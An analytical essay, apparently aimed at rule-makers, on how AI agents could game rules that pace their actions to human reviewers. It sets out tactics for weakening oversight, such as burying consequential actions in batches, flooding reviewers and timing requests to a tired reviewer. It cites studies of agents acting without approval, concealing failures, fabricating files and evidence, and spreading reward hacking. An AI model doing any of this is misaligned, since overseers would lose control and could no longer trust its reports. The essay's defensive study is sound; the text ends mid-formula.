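# How an AI agent could game a requirement to pace its actions to human reviewers

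## What a pacing requirement is and why it is proposed

A pacing requirement, or pacing rule, requires an AI agent to act no faster than its human reviewers can review what it does. An AI agent here is a program that uses a large language model to plan a step, carry it out with the tools it has, look at the result and repeat. Companies already use such agents to write production code, answer customers and process documents. A reviewer is a person who can approve, refuse or change what the agent proposes. A request is one item the agent submits to a reviewer for a decision, and it may contain one action or several.

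Most of an agent's actions matter little, such as opening a file, running a search or drafting a paragraph that someone will rewrite. A few are consequential, meaning that the harm would be large or hard to undo if they were wrong. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by the Australian government, mentions two cases. A coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live production database, and another agent deleted all the emails of Meta's alignment director even though she was watching.

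### The mismatch in speed

Suppose an agent takes 300 steps an hour and a reviewer needs five minutes to understand and judge each one. The reviewer can check only 12 steps an hour, so 24 of every 25 go unchecked, which is too many for the reviewer to catch up on by working harder.

Review time is hard to cut because a single step makes little sense without its context. To judge whether an agent should change a configuration file, the reviewer has to know what the agent is trying to achieve, which tools it has called and with what inputs, and what it did an hour ago. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that this information is dense, arrives quickly and sits in components that can change or disappear. They also argue that testing before release cannot replace review during the work, because nobody can list in advance all the action sequences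 open to a flexible agent.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a press report that agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) for production each week, and notes that this figure doesn't measure how closely anyone reads them. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of those. The monitors flag only one or two transcripts in a thousand, so people read roughly one in a million of all transcripts. At OpenAI, between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of the internal coding runs were escalated for further review. A rule that held Anthropic's agents to the pace of those human readers would stop nearly all of their work, so a workable rule can slow down only some of what agents do.

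The worry is much older than language models. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that because human action is slow, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified". He gave the example of a bottle factory running at maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner could have switched off the machines at any time in those six months, but he didn't know that he should. Wiener's remedy was for human understanding of the machine to develop in step with its performance. A pacing rule aims at the same balance by holding the machine back until human understanding catches up.

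### Corrigibility

The modern argument for pacing usually relies on the idea of corrigibility. A corrigible agent is disposed to keep people informed and able to correct or stop it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined the idea broadly in a 2017 post, *Corrigibility*, which credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with introducing the concept to AI and Robert Miles with naming it. Christiano wants AI systems that help him find out whether he built the right AI and correct any mistakes, "remain informed about the AI's behavior and avoid unpleasant surprises", make better decisions, acquire resources and "remain in effective control of them", and ensure that his AI systems continue to do all this. His list is wider than the narrow behaviours, such as respecting an off switch, that he says people often discuss in connection with corrigibility.

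People need time to stay informed and in control, because they have to take in information while their decisions can still change the outcome. Suppose an agent wipes a database at ten o'clock and someone reads its report at five past. They now know what happened, but the unpleasant surprise has already occurred and they have lost control over the database. So it seems that a corrigible agent must wait for people, at least before doing anything they could not reverse.

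The inference is weaker than it looks. An agent that took only reversible actions could run hours ahead of its reviewers and still leave them in control, because they could inspect the results later and undo what they disliked. A slow agent can still leave people uninformed if it explains itself badly. Speed is a proxy for the things on Christiano's list. It is attractive because an outsider can measure it by counting actions per hour in a log, whereas "effective control" is a matter of judgement.

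Christiano thought an agent would be corrigible, without special machinery, if it acted on its overseer's present preferences. Such an agent switches off when told to because the overseer prefers that. By the same reasoning, it would slow down for a reviewer who wanted it to. He also argued that corrigibility has a broad "basin of attraction", meaning that an agent that is corrigible enough will help people fix what is still wrong with it. It can do this before it is fully aligned, when it does not yet pursue everything its overseers intend, including the purpose behind their rules. But he granted that an agent trained to be corrigible may fail in unfamiliar conditions, and that learned corrigibility does not adequately protect against such failures.

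A pacing rule imposed from outside matters most when nobody can vouch for the agent's disposition. It gives people time to notice an error while they can still correct it. That time may not help, however, because an agent can win approval by misleading the reviewer as well as by deserving it.

### Operator-looping and its proviso

Yudkowsky, who has written on AI risk for decades, put a more direct version of the idea into a work of fiction, *mad investor chaos and the woman of asmodeus*. *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* explains that the story describes a world with plans for a limited AI, for use in an emergency, with every safeguard its people could devise. One of its design principles is operator-looping, which means that human operators should do any vital piece of the system's thinking that they can. They would have had no reason to build the system if they could do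 the whole job themselves, so they do only some subtasks. They must be able to understand those subtasks, and their involvement must not slow the system so much that it becomes useless.

Operator-looping requires more of people than a pacing rule. The operator performs the step, whereas a reviewer under a pacing rule judges a step the agent has already worked out. Judging is quicker but gives weaker protection. Mitchell and colleagues note that people agree more readily with an AI system's decision when they see it before forming their own.

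A pacing requirement also has to leave the agent useful. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues from a legal perspective that even effective oversight can be costly and can undermine the main reason for deploying an agent, which is that it works on its own. A company that holds its agent strictly to human speed pays for both an agent and a reviewer but gets work at the reviewer's pace, so it will be under constant pressure to loosen the rule. This is why there is interest in rules that use the reviewer's time only where it improves safety.

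### Review capacity and catch rate

How much safety the minutes buy depends on review capacity, the amount of careful review that the reviewers can give in a period. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on AI output in fields where errors are expensive, states the constraint simply. Let V be the number of outputs that need review in a period, L the reviewer time that one proper review takes, and C the reviewer time available. Real review of everything is possible only if

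V × L ≤ C.

Consider an agent that proposes 400 actions a day, 4 of them consequential. It has one reviewer, who has 240 minutes a day for the work and needs 6 minutes for a careful check. Review capacity is then 40 careful checks a day, a tenth of what the agent proposes. Checking everything properly would take 2,400 minutes, or forty hours of review for each day of the agent's work. If the reviewer spreads the available time evenly, each action gets 36 seconds. (The numbers are illustrative, and no real deployment stands behind them.)

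Hiring more reviewers helps, but *Flow-by-Flow* gives reasons to expect the overload to last. People remain accountable for errors, so they cannot hand the duty of review to the machine. Training, tools and recruitment raise review capacity more slowly than AI-assisted output can grow. And where anyone can submit work, nothing limits submissions to what reviewers can check. A pacing rule would impose that limit on a single agent.

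Overload lowers the catch rate, the probability that a reviewer refuses an action that should be refused. The best evidence in *Flow-by-Flow* comes from patent offices. When examiners are promoted and get fewer hours for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less valid on average. So people with less time per item seem to become more lenient as well as more error-prone. Patent examiners don't supervise software agents, though, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that nearly all the empirical work on oversight that it draws on predates long-running agents, and that researchers have rarely tested whether the findings apply to them.

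*Queue & AI* (2026) presents a model that suggests why even a conscientious reviewer would behave this way. The reviewer glances at a piece of AI work, estimates the probability that it contains an error, and checks it properly only if that probability exceeds a threshold. Each minute of checking delays everything else in the queue, so the threshold rises as the queue grows, and the reviewer approves some work without the proper check it would have received on a quiet day. The threshold falls when a missed error would do more harm or when checking is more effective. In this model, pacing helps by shortening the queue, so that careful review delays less work and is more often worth doing.

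An organisation can roughly estimate its catch rate. Reid and colleagues recommend inserting known errors into the stream of approvals and counting how many the reviewers catch. For past cases, where nobody planted the error, they would first establish the right answer with ample time and resources, then compare it with what reviewers catch under their normal load. The method works only for kinds of failure that somebody has already thought of, so the result is weak evidence of how well reviewers would catch unfamiliar ones.

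### Forms a pacing rule can take

The simplest form is a minimum wait, measured in clock time. The agent either announces an action and pauses for a fixed time before taking it, or leaves a fixed interval between actions. The wait is meant to give a person the chance to step in, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will be available. With six minutes between actions, the example agent could take 240 actions in 24 hours, and its reviewer would be on duty for 40 of them. Much therefore depends on what happens by default when nobody answers a request, and under a plain waiting rule the action goes ahead.

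Requiring approval before each action reverses that default. The aim is that the agent does nothing without a person's consent, and the rule-maker measures whether every action has a recorded approval. The agent has to wait for the reviewer's answer, but it can easily act before the reviewer understands what they approved, because an approval takes a second and a careful check takes six minutes. Mitchell and colleagues describe the "approval fatigue" that sets in when users answer prompt after prompt and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

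A cap on requests limits how many the agent can submit in a day. If the cap equals the reviewer's daily capacity, the reviewer has time to check each request properly. A cap makes sense only alongside a duty to seek approval, since otherwise the agent could comply by never asking.

Many designers prefer to require approval only before irreversible actions. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that the agent show its plan before anything consequential begins, and that it stop for confirmation when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside its ordinary scope. Reid and colleagues would likewise let automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions and send the rest to people. The aim is to focus human attention on actions whose effects would be hard to undo. The rule-maker has to measure the class of each action and whether the actions in the protected class have approval.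 In the example, this form of approval takes by far the least reviewer time. Four careful checks take 24 minutes, a tenth of the reviewer's time, and the other 396 actions run at full speed. However, the method depends on sorting actions correctly, because if the agent or a faulty filter classes a consequential action as harmless, no reviewer sees it beforehand.

The most elaborate form ties the agent's pace to the measured workload of its reviewers. Reid and colleagues propose a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, set by risk level and time period. They would track how long requests wait, how many approvals a reviewer gives per hour, how long each one takes, how often reviewers overrule the agent and how many planted errors they find. When the load exceeds the limit, the system must add delay, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. The aim is to keep the catch rate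 from falling on bad days as well as average ones, and this form comes closest to measuring what the rule is for. Mitchell and colleagues, who propose similar measurements, concede that these amount to workplace surveillance and are subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once it becomes a target.

Real rules can combine these forms. For the agent with 400 actions a day, one version might require only that a reviewer approve every action. The reviewer can comply by giving each action 36 seconds, and the log will show 400 approvals. A stricter version also caps requests at 40 a day. If each request holds one action, every action can have its full six minutes, but the agent then needs ten days for what it could otherwise do in one, and the proviso about usefulness starts to apply. Either version leaves some room for gaming, which means meeting the measured terms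 in a way chosen or learned because it weakens the rule's purpose. For instance, the cap limits how many requests the agent can make but not how many actions it can put in each.

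## What counts as gaming the requirement, and how it can arise

The agent in the earlier example proposes 400 actions a day, 4 of them consequential. Its reviewer has 240 minutes, and the rule caps the agent at 40 requests, so it has to group actions to finish the day's work. It could send 40 groups of 10. If the reviewer spends 6 minutes on each request and divides the time evenly, every action gets 36 seconds, the same as with no cap. Or the agent could send each consequential action in its own request and put the other 396 into 36 groups of 11.

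| | Forty groups of ten | Four single requests and 36 groups of eleven |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 40 | 40 |
| Reviewer time | 240 minutes | 240 minutes |
| Time per consequential action | 36 seconds | 6 minutes |
| Time per routine action | 36 seconds | about 33 seconds |

If the agent singles out the consequential actions instead of sending forty equal groups, reviewers spend about three seconds less on each routine action and ten times as long on each consequential one. A rule-maker who compares the day's totals with the cap would see no difference between the two schedules. An agent that sends equal groups has wasted most of the protection the cap could give, but whether it has gamed the cap depends on why it chose them.

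### Three conditions

An agent games a pacing rule when all of the following hold:

1. The agent meets the measured terms of the rule.
2. Review is weaker than it would have been under another course that complies equally well.
3. That weakness helps explain why the agent took the course it did.

The measured terms are whatever the rule-maker counts, which is requests under the cap and each reviewer's load under the workload limits that Reid and colleagues propose. If "load" means the number of requests, the agent can lower it by grouping its actions into fewer requests, although the reviewer still has as much to read.

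Review is weaker when reviewers have a lower catch rate, where actions that would do more harm count for more. The weighting matters because when the agent singles out four actions among 400, reviewers pay slightly less attention to each of the 396 routine ones.

The comparison should be limited, too, to a course that was open to the agent, would have got the same work done and would have taken no more of the reviewer's time. Almost any agent could strengthen review by doing less, for instance by proposing only its four consequential actions, but doing the full day's work instead is not gaming. The agent must also have been able to tell which actions were consequential, since otherwise it could not have singled them out.

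The requirement that the weakness help explain the choice is the hardest to apply. An agent might send equal groups partly because they are simpler to assemble and partly because they pass review more easily. That still counts as gaming, though less so than if ease of approval were the only reason. The explanation can also lie in the agent's training rather than its thoughts, if training favoured equal groups because reviewers let them through.

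### Breach, overload and triage

An agent that sends a forty-first request, or acts without approval, has broken the rule. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) describes two runs of a task in which an agent was short of 500 credits and policy required finance approval for transfers between teams. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and explained that it had not made the transfer because it lacked approval. GLM-5.1 moved the 500 credits without approval and wrote that Finance would reconcile the transfer afterwards, so it broke the rule even though it left an honest record. A rule-maker can find such a breach by checking the log against the rule, and respond by enforcing the rule more strictly. Stricter enforcement of the 40-request cap would not affect the forty equal groups, because they already comply.

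Overload can also weaken review without any gaming by the agent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on a mode that approves everything because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompts showed a command without its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. All of these problems could arise even if the agent gained nothing from the confusion. The software's designers decided when the agent would ask and what it would display, and the agent may have had no better option.

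Triage can also look suspicious, because an agent that triages deliberately shows its reviewer less. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an agent and a simulated overseer learned together in small decision problems where needless oversight reduced their reward. Over ten training runs, the agent learned to ask for oversight at 97.9% or more of the risky steps and at between 0 and 19.3% of the safe ones, which concentrated oversight where it could prevent harm. The agent that singles out its four consequential actions under the 40-request cap is triaging in a similar way. The experiment provides little evidence about gaming, since its agent and overseer shared a goal, but it does show that training can produce good triage when the reward favours it.

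### Some hard cases

Suppose the reviewer asks for groups of ten because switching between requests tires her. The agent groups its actions because she asked, so it is not gaming the cap even if review suffers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists batch review among the ordinary forms of human oversight, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend that an agent present each logical unit of work when it is complete, so that the reviewer can judge related actions together. But suppose the agent knows that four of the actions are consequential, the reviewer does not, and the agent keeps quiet because the groups are passing easily. The agent is then gaming the cap by withholding what it knows, even though she asked for the grouping. A corrigible agent would tell her about the four actions and let her decide again.

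Suppose an agent finishes its work just before 5 p.m. and asks for approval at 5, when the reviewer is tired and about to leave. She would probably review it better the next morning, but the agent asked then because the work ended then. If the agent would still have asked at 5 had she started her shift at 4 and been fresh, her tiredness did not affect the timing. An agent that had the request ready at 2 and held it until 5 may have been waiting for her to tire. The request log shows the same time in both cases, so the rule-maker also needs to know when the work was finished.

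In a third case, the agent has a request ready at 5 p.m. but holds it until nine the next morning because the reviewer will be rested then. The agent is timing its request around her state, just as it would be if it waited until she was exhausted, but this delay makes the review stronger, so it isn't gaming. A rule against considering the reviewer's condition at all would therefore forbid considerate delays like this one. The case is still uncomfortable for rule-makers, because an agent that can predict when she will be rested can also predict when she will be tired.

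### Does the agent gain from weaker attention?

A rule-maker can often work out what an agent stood to gain from its requests, even though a log of them does not show why the agent made them. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) does this by drawing a system as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. One node represents the agent's decision, one or more represent its utility (the quantity it tries to maximise), and the rest represent other features of the situation. The agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable if controlling that variable is a means to more utility. The diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the utility.

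Their own example is a system that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. Posts influence a user's opinions, which influence what the user clicks on, so the system may gain by changing those opinions, for instance with posts that stir strong emotions and make clicks easier to predict. They suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions earns it nothing.

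Under a pacing rule, the agent decides how to group and time its requests. This affects how much attention reviewers give each consequential action, which in turn affects whether they approve it. If the agent gets credit for approved work, its schedule affects its utility through reviewers' attention and approval.

The formal definition isolates that path from everything else the schedule might change. Call the attention X and the utility U. An incentive on X exists if, for every optimal policy π*,

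E[U with X as it would be under decision d] ≠ E[U],

where both expectations are taken under π*, given what the agent observes when it decides. The left side changes only the attention, to what some other decision d would have produced, and leaves the rest of the situation as π* made it.

As a made-up example, suppose one consequential action in four ought to be refused. The reviewer catches 90% of these when each action gets six minutes, as it does alone, and 20% when each gets 36 seconds, as it does in a group of ten. The reviewer judges the actions in a group one by one and never refuses a sound one. If the agent scores one point for each approved action, a consequential action earns on average 1 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.95 points in a group of ten and 1 − 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.775 points alone, so the agent does better with equal groups. If we keep the groups but restore six minutes of attention to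 each consequential action, the expected score falls to 0.775. The agent therefore has an incentive to reduce the reviewer's attention, since it gains 0.7 points a day over four consequential actions.

Suppose instead that the agent loses ten points for each bad action that gets through, because someone later traces the damage. A consequential action now earns 0.5 points alone and −1.25 in a group, so the agent does better by submitting it alone. The diagram has the same path in both versions, so the rule-maker can see from it that attention matters to the agent, but not whether the agent would prefer more or less of it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that their graphs cannot be used to compare the strength of different incentives. To use the method, the rule-maker must also know the causal relationships, which is easier for a reward someone designed than for a reviewer's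 habits.

Side effects do not count as incentives under the definition. If an agent's score came from an automatic test that no approval could affect, its requests might exhaust the reviewer without the agent gaining anything from her exhaustion, which in causal terms is honest overload. A rule that requires approval before action makes it hard to keep side effects separate from incentives, because it gives an agent that cannot finish its task without approval a stake in whatever affects approval, including how closely the reviewer looks.

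*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intention from an instrumental control incentive. Intention concerns why an agent chose its policy, whereas the incentive concerns whether an optimal policy would benefit or suffer from control over the variable. An agent with something to gain from a tired reviewer might group its actions for some unrelated reason. A trained language model is also not an optimal policy for any reward we can write down. The causal test is therefore best used before deployment, to find where gaming would benefit the agent.

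### A human precedent

People have long responded to measured targets in the same way. English hospitals had a target that patients spend no more than four hours in an emergency department. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, 2006) describes patients who waited in queues of ambulances outside until the hospital was confident it could deal with them within the limit. Time spent in the ambulances did not count towards the four hours, so patients waited longer than the recorded figures suggested, and the ambulances holding them could not answer other calls.

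The case fits the definition fairly well. A hospital that did this could meet the target as measured, but it served patients worse than one that met the target by treating people faster, and it had a reason to do this only because nobody measured the time outside. This closely resembles gaming a request cap, since in both cases work moves to a place where nobody counts it. The analogy is weaker on motive, because hospital managers knew the target and what would happen if they missed it, whereas an agent can end up gaming a rule without any such understanding.

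### Planning, learning and accident

An agent games the requirement by planning when it works out that a course of action will weaken review and takes it for that reason. It needs to know the rule, have some idea of what the reviewer notices, and want something an attentive reviewer might refuse. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent able to predict what an overseer is unlikely to inspect could choose its plans, explanations or timing to keep problematic behaviour undetected.

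Learning from approvals requires much less of the agent. Suppose approval earns reward, and the agent submits groups of actions whose size varies at random during training. If reviewers approve large groups more often, training makes large groups more common. The trained agent may then submit actions in groups of ten without representing the reviewer at all. Weak review still explains the habit, because careful review would have kept it from spreading. Interviewing such an agent or reading its reasoning might reveal nothing wrong.

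The same schedule can also appear by accident. A programmer may have set the group size to ten, or several agents may share a reviewer without any of them tracking the total. *EAIR* (2026) reports a similar case in 60 simulated runs with ten models, where agents could make payments to customers. An agent could approve payments up to $20 itself, and the quarter's total was capped at $40. The total exceeded the cap in 48 runs, and in 47 of these, several agents made payments that were individually permitted but together went over the cap. Only one of the 48 runs contained an explicit acknowledgement of the cap.

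That pattern suggests the agents never noticed the limit, which makes accident a plausible explanation but not an established one. In 68.8% of the runs that went over, the agent whose payment crossed the cap could see the earlier total, and *EAIR* itself classes the experiment as gaming of performance targets. The agents together also broke the cap, so strictly this was a breach rather than compliant gaming. The same arithmetic still applies to pacing, since ten agents could each respect a cap of 40 requests and together send one reviewer 400.

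An accidental schedule is not gaming at first, because weak review did not cause it. It can become gaming if the developers train the next version of the agent on the approvals obtained under that schedule. They may never notice the change, since the groups of ten look the same as before. A programmer can quickly fix an unlucky default, but this may not be enough once the agent has learned to benefit from weak review, because it may find another way to do so.

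### The approval feedback loop

Mitchell and colleagues describe how learning from approvals could create a feedback loop. An alert reviewer examines a plan and may withhold approval, while a tired one approves quickly and accepts any fluent rationale. If developers treat both kinds of approval as evidence of success, training begins to favour whatever discourages careful oversight, such as confident summaries, less friction and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. These make the reviewer's judgement worse, and her approvals then go into the next round of training. This can happen without any developer wanting tired reviewers, as long as the approval they measure differs from the correct, well-examined action they want.

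This is an argument in a position paper. Nobody has demonstrated the whole loop with real reviewers, though there is some evidence for its first step. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers approved 14.5 percentage points more of the agents' code as they gained experience. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They concluded that permission systems should not treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, because the approvals may reflect fatigue.

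The loop could also run without retraining the underlying model. Salerno and colleagues mention a system called Hedwig, which learns guidelines from developers' decisions and feedback and uses them to adjust when a coding agent seeks further input. This could avoid a great deal of pointless review. But if developers made some of those decisions when they were too tired to read the request, the system might learn to stop asking about things they would have refused when rested. This is a possible consequence of the design, but nobody has reported that it happens with Hedwig.

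### Early experiments on training against human feedback

There is better evidence that training a model to win approval can lead to misleading behaviour. In 2024, two groups showed that training against imperfect human feedback can teach a model to win approval it doesn't deserve. Their models were small by today's standards and neither group studied pacing, so the results are historical background. They are still relevant because both groups changed the training and measured the effects.

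In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two models with 7 billion parameters each, using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that score well on a stand-in for human ratings. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. People judged outputs from before and after this training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. They earned more for correct judgements, and nobody told them which version of a model they were judging.

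Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across three set-ups, while correctness barely improved. Among questions that both versions of a model got wrong, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one question-answering set-up, from 46.7% to 70.2% in the other, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs.

Reviewers used the full three minutes for answers both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on programs afterwards (558 seconds against 540). After training, the question-answering model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and fabricated more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests that reviewers tended to write. This finding is awkward for a pacing rule because the rule protects reviewers' time, and here the same amount of time produced less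 effective review.

Wen and colleagues never instructed their models to mislead anyone. They also gave models the same kind of training with a reward for true correctness, and those models misled people far less often when wrong. This points to the imperfect reward as the cause.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. The user could not see the error and rated the model badly for mentioning it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers filtered problematic conversations out of the training data, the model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to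 detect.

Williams and colleagues also varied how many simulated users would reward harmful behaviour. When only 2% would, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and misbehave only with them. An agent that knew which person would receive a request might likewise learn that one reviewer approves easily. An organisation's average catch rate could then look healthy while the risky requests went to its most lenient reviewer. The researchers tested no real users, though, and they point out that paid raters are harder to target because a model usually has no information about them.

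Their experiment gives another reason to be cautious about judging gaming from an agent's own account. When made to reason before answering, the trained models almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing. A rule-maker who asked such an agent why it grouped its actions might get an answer that sounded sincere but was unrelated to the real cause.

### What work from 2025 and 2026 adds

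Later experiments have moved from chat models to agents that use tools, where the reviewer often knows only what the agent reports. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested 11 models on 200 tasks, each with something broken in its setting, such as a missing tool or a file without the answer. They counted an agent as deceptive if its final report made the task look more successful than the record of its actions did. Agents that could not open a file they had to read failed to report this in 62.5% of cases on average, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2. When a file they had to download did not exist, they fabricated one in 45% of cases.

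Here too, the users never asked for deception. In the three models given explicit instructions not to guess and to report problems, concealment fell from 64–83% of cases to 25–50%. It also fell sharply when the researchers stopped demanding a fixed answer format, which suggests that pressure to fill in a form caused some of it. Guo and colleagues think concealment can arise without any aim to deceive, from training that rewards helpful-looking answers and from error messages that agents treat as minor glitches. The results therefore show that agents hide failures from the people they work for, but not that they do so because it weakens review. Whatever the agent's reason, a false report may mislead even a reviewer who takes the time to read it carefully.

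The most recent evidence is about how cheating spreads once it has been accepted. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems that contained a faulty test. Correct code failed that test, and the instructions forbade tailoring code to it. In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. When agents could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. Even one sentence stating that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests had a large effect. Of the lone agents who saw it, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record and no such sentence.

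Refusing a cheat only partly prevented later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

All these agents were breaking an explicit rule, so they were not gaming in the compliant sense, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. But the work shows how quickly such behaviour can arise. The models' weights stayed fixed, so the agents picked it up from a shared record without further training. Gaming could plausibly spread through an approval log in the same way. If reviewers approve a group of ten actions that includes a consequential one, other agents that can read the approval may copy the format before anyone retrains anything. They might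 copy it more readily than the cheat because it breaks no rule.

There appears to be no published experiment that places an agent under a pacing rule and tests whether it games that rule. The nearest, *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), simulates both the flood of requests and the reviewer who tires under it. It would not be hard to design a direct test that gives an agent the 40-request cap and two kinds of reviewer. One would divide six minutes among the actions in a request, and the other would spend six minutes on every action however the agent grouped them. The agent would need experience of both to learn or work out the difference. If it buried consequential actions in groups only when grouping reduced scrutiny, the weakness of review would be the likely explanation, whereas a habit or a default would better explain its sending the same groups to both reviewers.

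## Flooding reviewers with items

A rule that requires approval before each action doesn't limit how many approvals an agent may seek. An agent can wait for every answer and still weaken review by flooding the reviewer, sending so many items that each gets little attention. It might split one step into ten, ask about harmless steps, or resubmit requests the reviewer has already answered with slight changes to the wording or details. The log will show an approval for every action, and the agent will look more careful than one that asks less.

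A high volume of items weakens review in several ways. Reviewers have less time for each item. They may also become habituated and inspect requests less closely after approving many similar ones. And since the extra items are mostly harmless, harmful ones become rarer, and people are worse at spotting what they rarely see. These effects need different remedies. Hiring a second reviewer doubles the time for each item but doesn't make harmful items more common, and a quiet day gives a reviewer more time but may not break her habit of clicking "approve".

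### Less time for each item

Suppose a reviewer who has not yet found a fault is as likely to find it in the next minute as she was in the last, and that she needs three minutes on average. Her catch rate after t minutes is then

1 − e^(−t/3).

Six minutes per item gives a catch rate of about 86%, and 36 seconds gives about 18%. The curve is illustrative, since nobody appears to have measured one for people reviewing agents' actions. If she divides her 240 minutes evenly among N items, each gets 240/N minutes and the catch rate is 1 − e^(−80/N).

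| Items in a day | Time for each | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6 minutes | 86% |
| 80 | 3 minutes | 63% |
| 160 | 90 seconds | 39% |
| 400 | 36 seconds | 18% |
| 1,200 | 12 seconds | 6% |

Once the volume is high, doubling it nearly halves the catch rate. Suppose the day's work includes one action that the reviewer should refuse. If the agent sends 40 items, that action gets through 14% of the time. If it adds 360 harmless items, the action gets through 82% of the time. An agent that earns credit for approved work and faces no penalty for asking would gain from the extra items even if they were otherwise useless.

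Flooding depends on the extra items being harmless, so that reviewers use up time where there is nothing to find. If all 400 items were equally likely to be bad, reviewers would catch about twice as many bad actions by spending 36 seconds on each as by spending six minutes on each of 40, because they find more in the first minute of reading than in the sixth.

A reviewer does not have to divide her time evenly. If she could recognise the four consequential actions by glancing at every item for ten seconds, she could give those four the full six minutes each and still get through 1,296 items a day. The agent would have to submit a very large number of items to overwhelm her, unless it also made the consequential ones hard to recognise.

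In another respect the curve overestimates reviewers, because it implies that they will find any fault given enough time. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing agents and found that they tested the code and looked over its results but did not run the check that could have revealed a hidden fault. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, even though their success at finding defects varied a lot. Reviewers like these would miss some faults however few items they had.

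The best field evidence on review time comes from the US patent examiners mentioned earlier, who grant more patents once promotion leaves them fewer hours for each application. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, followed nearly 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. For artificial intelligence applications, for example, the time allowed falls from 45.1 hours at the lowest grade in the comparison to 23.4 at the highest. As their time roughly halved, examiners' grant rates rose by 10 to 19 percentage points, depending on the analysis.

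Easier applications probably don't explain the rise in grant rates, since supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field. Grant rates also rose after earlier promotions that left supervision unchanged, so the rise probably isn't only due to the most senior examiners signing off their own decisions, which might make them more lenient. The additional grants probably included mistakes, because after promotions that cut examiners' time, the inventors whose patents they granted were less likely to succeed at the European and Japanese offices, which apply similar standards and spend more on each application.

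Frakes and Wasserman also explain why haste makes examiners more lenient instead of causing errors in both directions. The law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who cannot give a reason to refuse it has to grant it. Permission prompts have a similar bias in practice, because approving takes one click while refusing holds up the work. Flooding helps the agent only where hurried reviewers tend to approve, because if they refused whatever they had no time to check, a flood would block the agent's own work.

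### Habituation and the trouble with approval rates

*Habituation at the Gate* covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. Between the first tenth of each person's reviews and the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on the code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which probably reflects longer queues more than slower reading.

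Reviewers may instead have commented less because the code improved. All four main agents received updates during the period, and the study did not measure code quality. It treats the fall in comments as a sign of habituation, on the grounds that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting as closely. That argument does not rule out the possibility that better code gave reviewers less to comment on.

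Two further checks help somewhat. First, approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done but hardly at all with the calendar date. If updates to the agents had caused the rise, approval should have risen with the date. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, and half the reviewers contributed 17 reviews or fewer, so the two effects are hard to separate. Second, approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything. This result is equally consistent with reviewers becoming habituated to agents and with the agents improving.

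Any approval rate is ambiguous in this way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accept 93% of permission prompts. Let q be the share of prompts that users ought to refuse and c their catch rate. If they never refuse a sound action, the approval rate is

1 − q × c.

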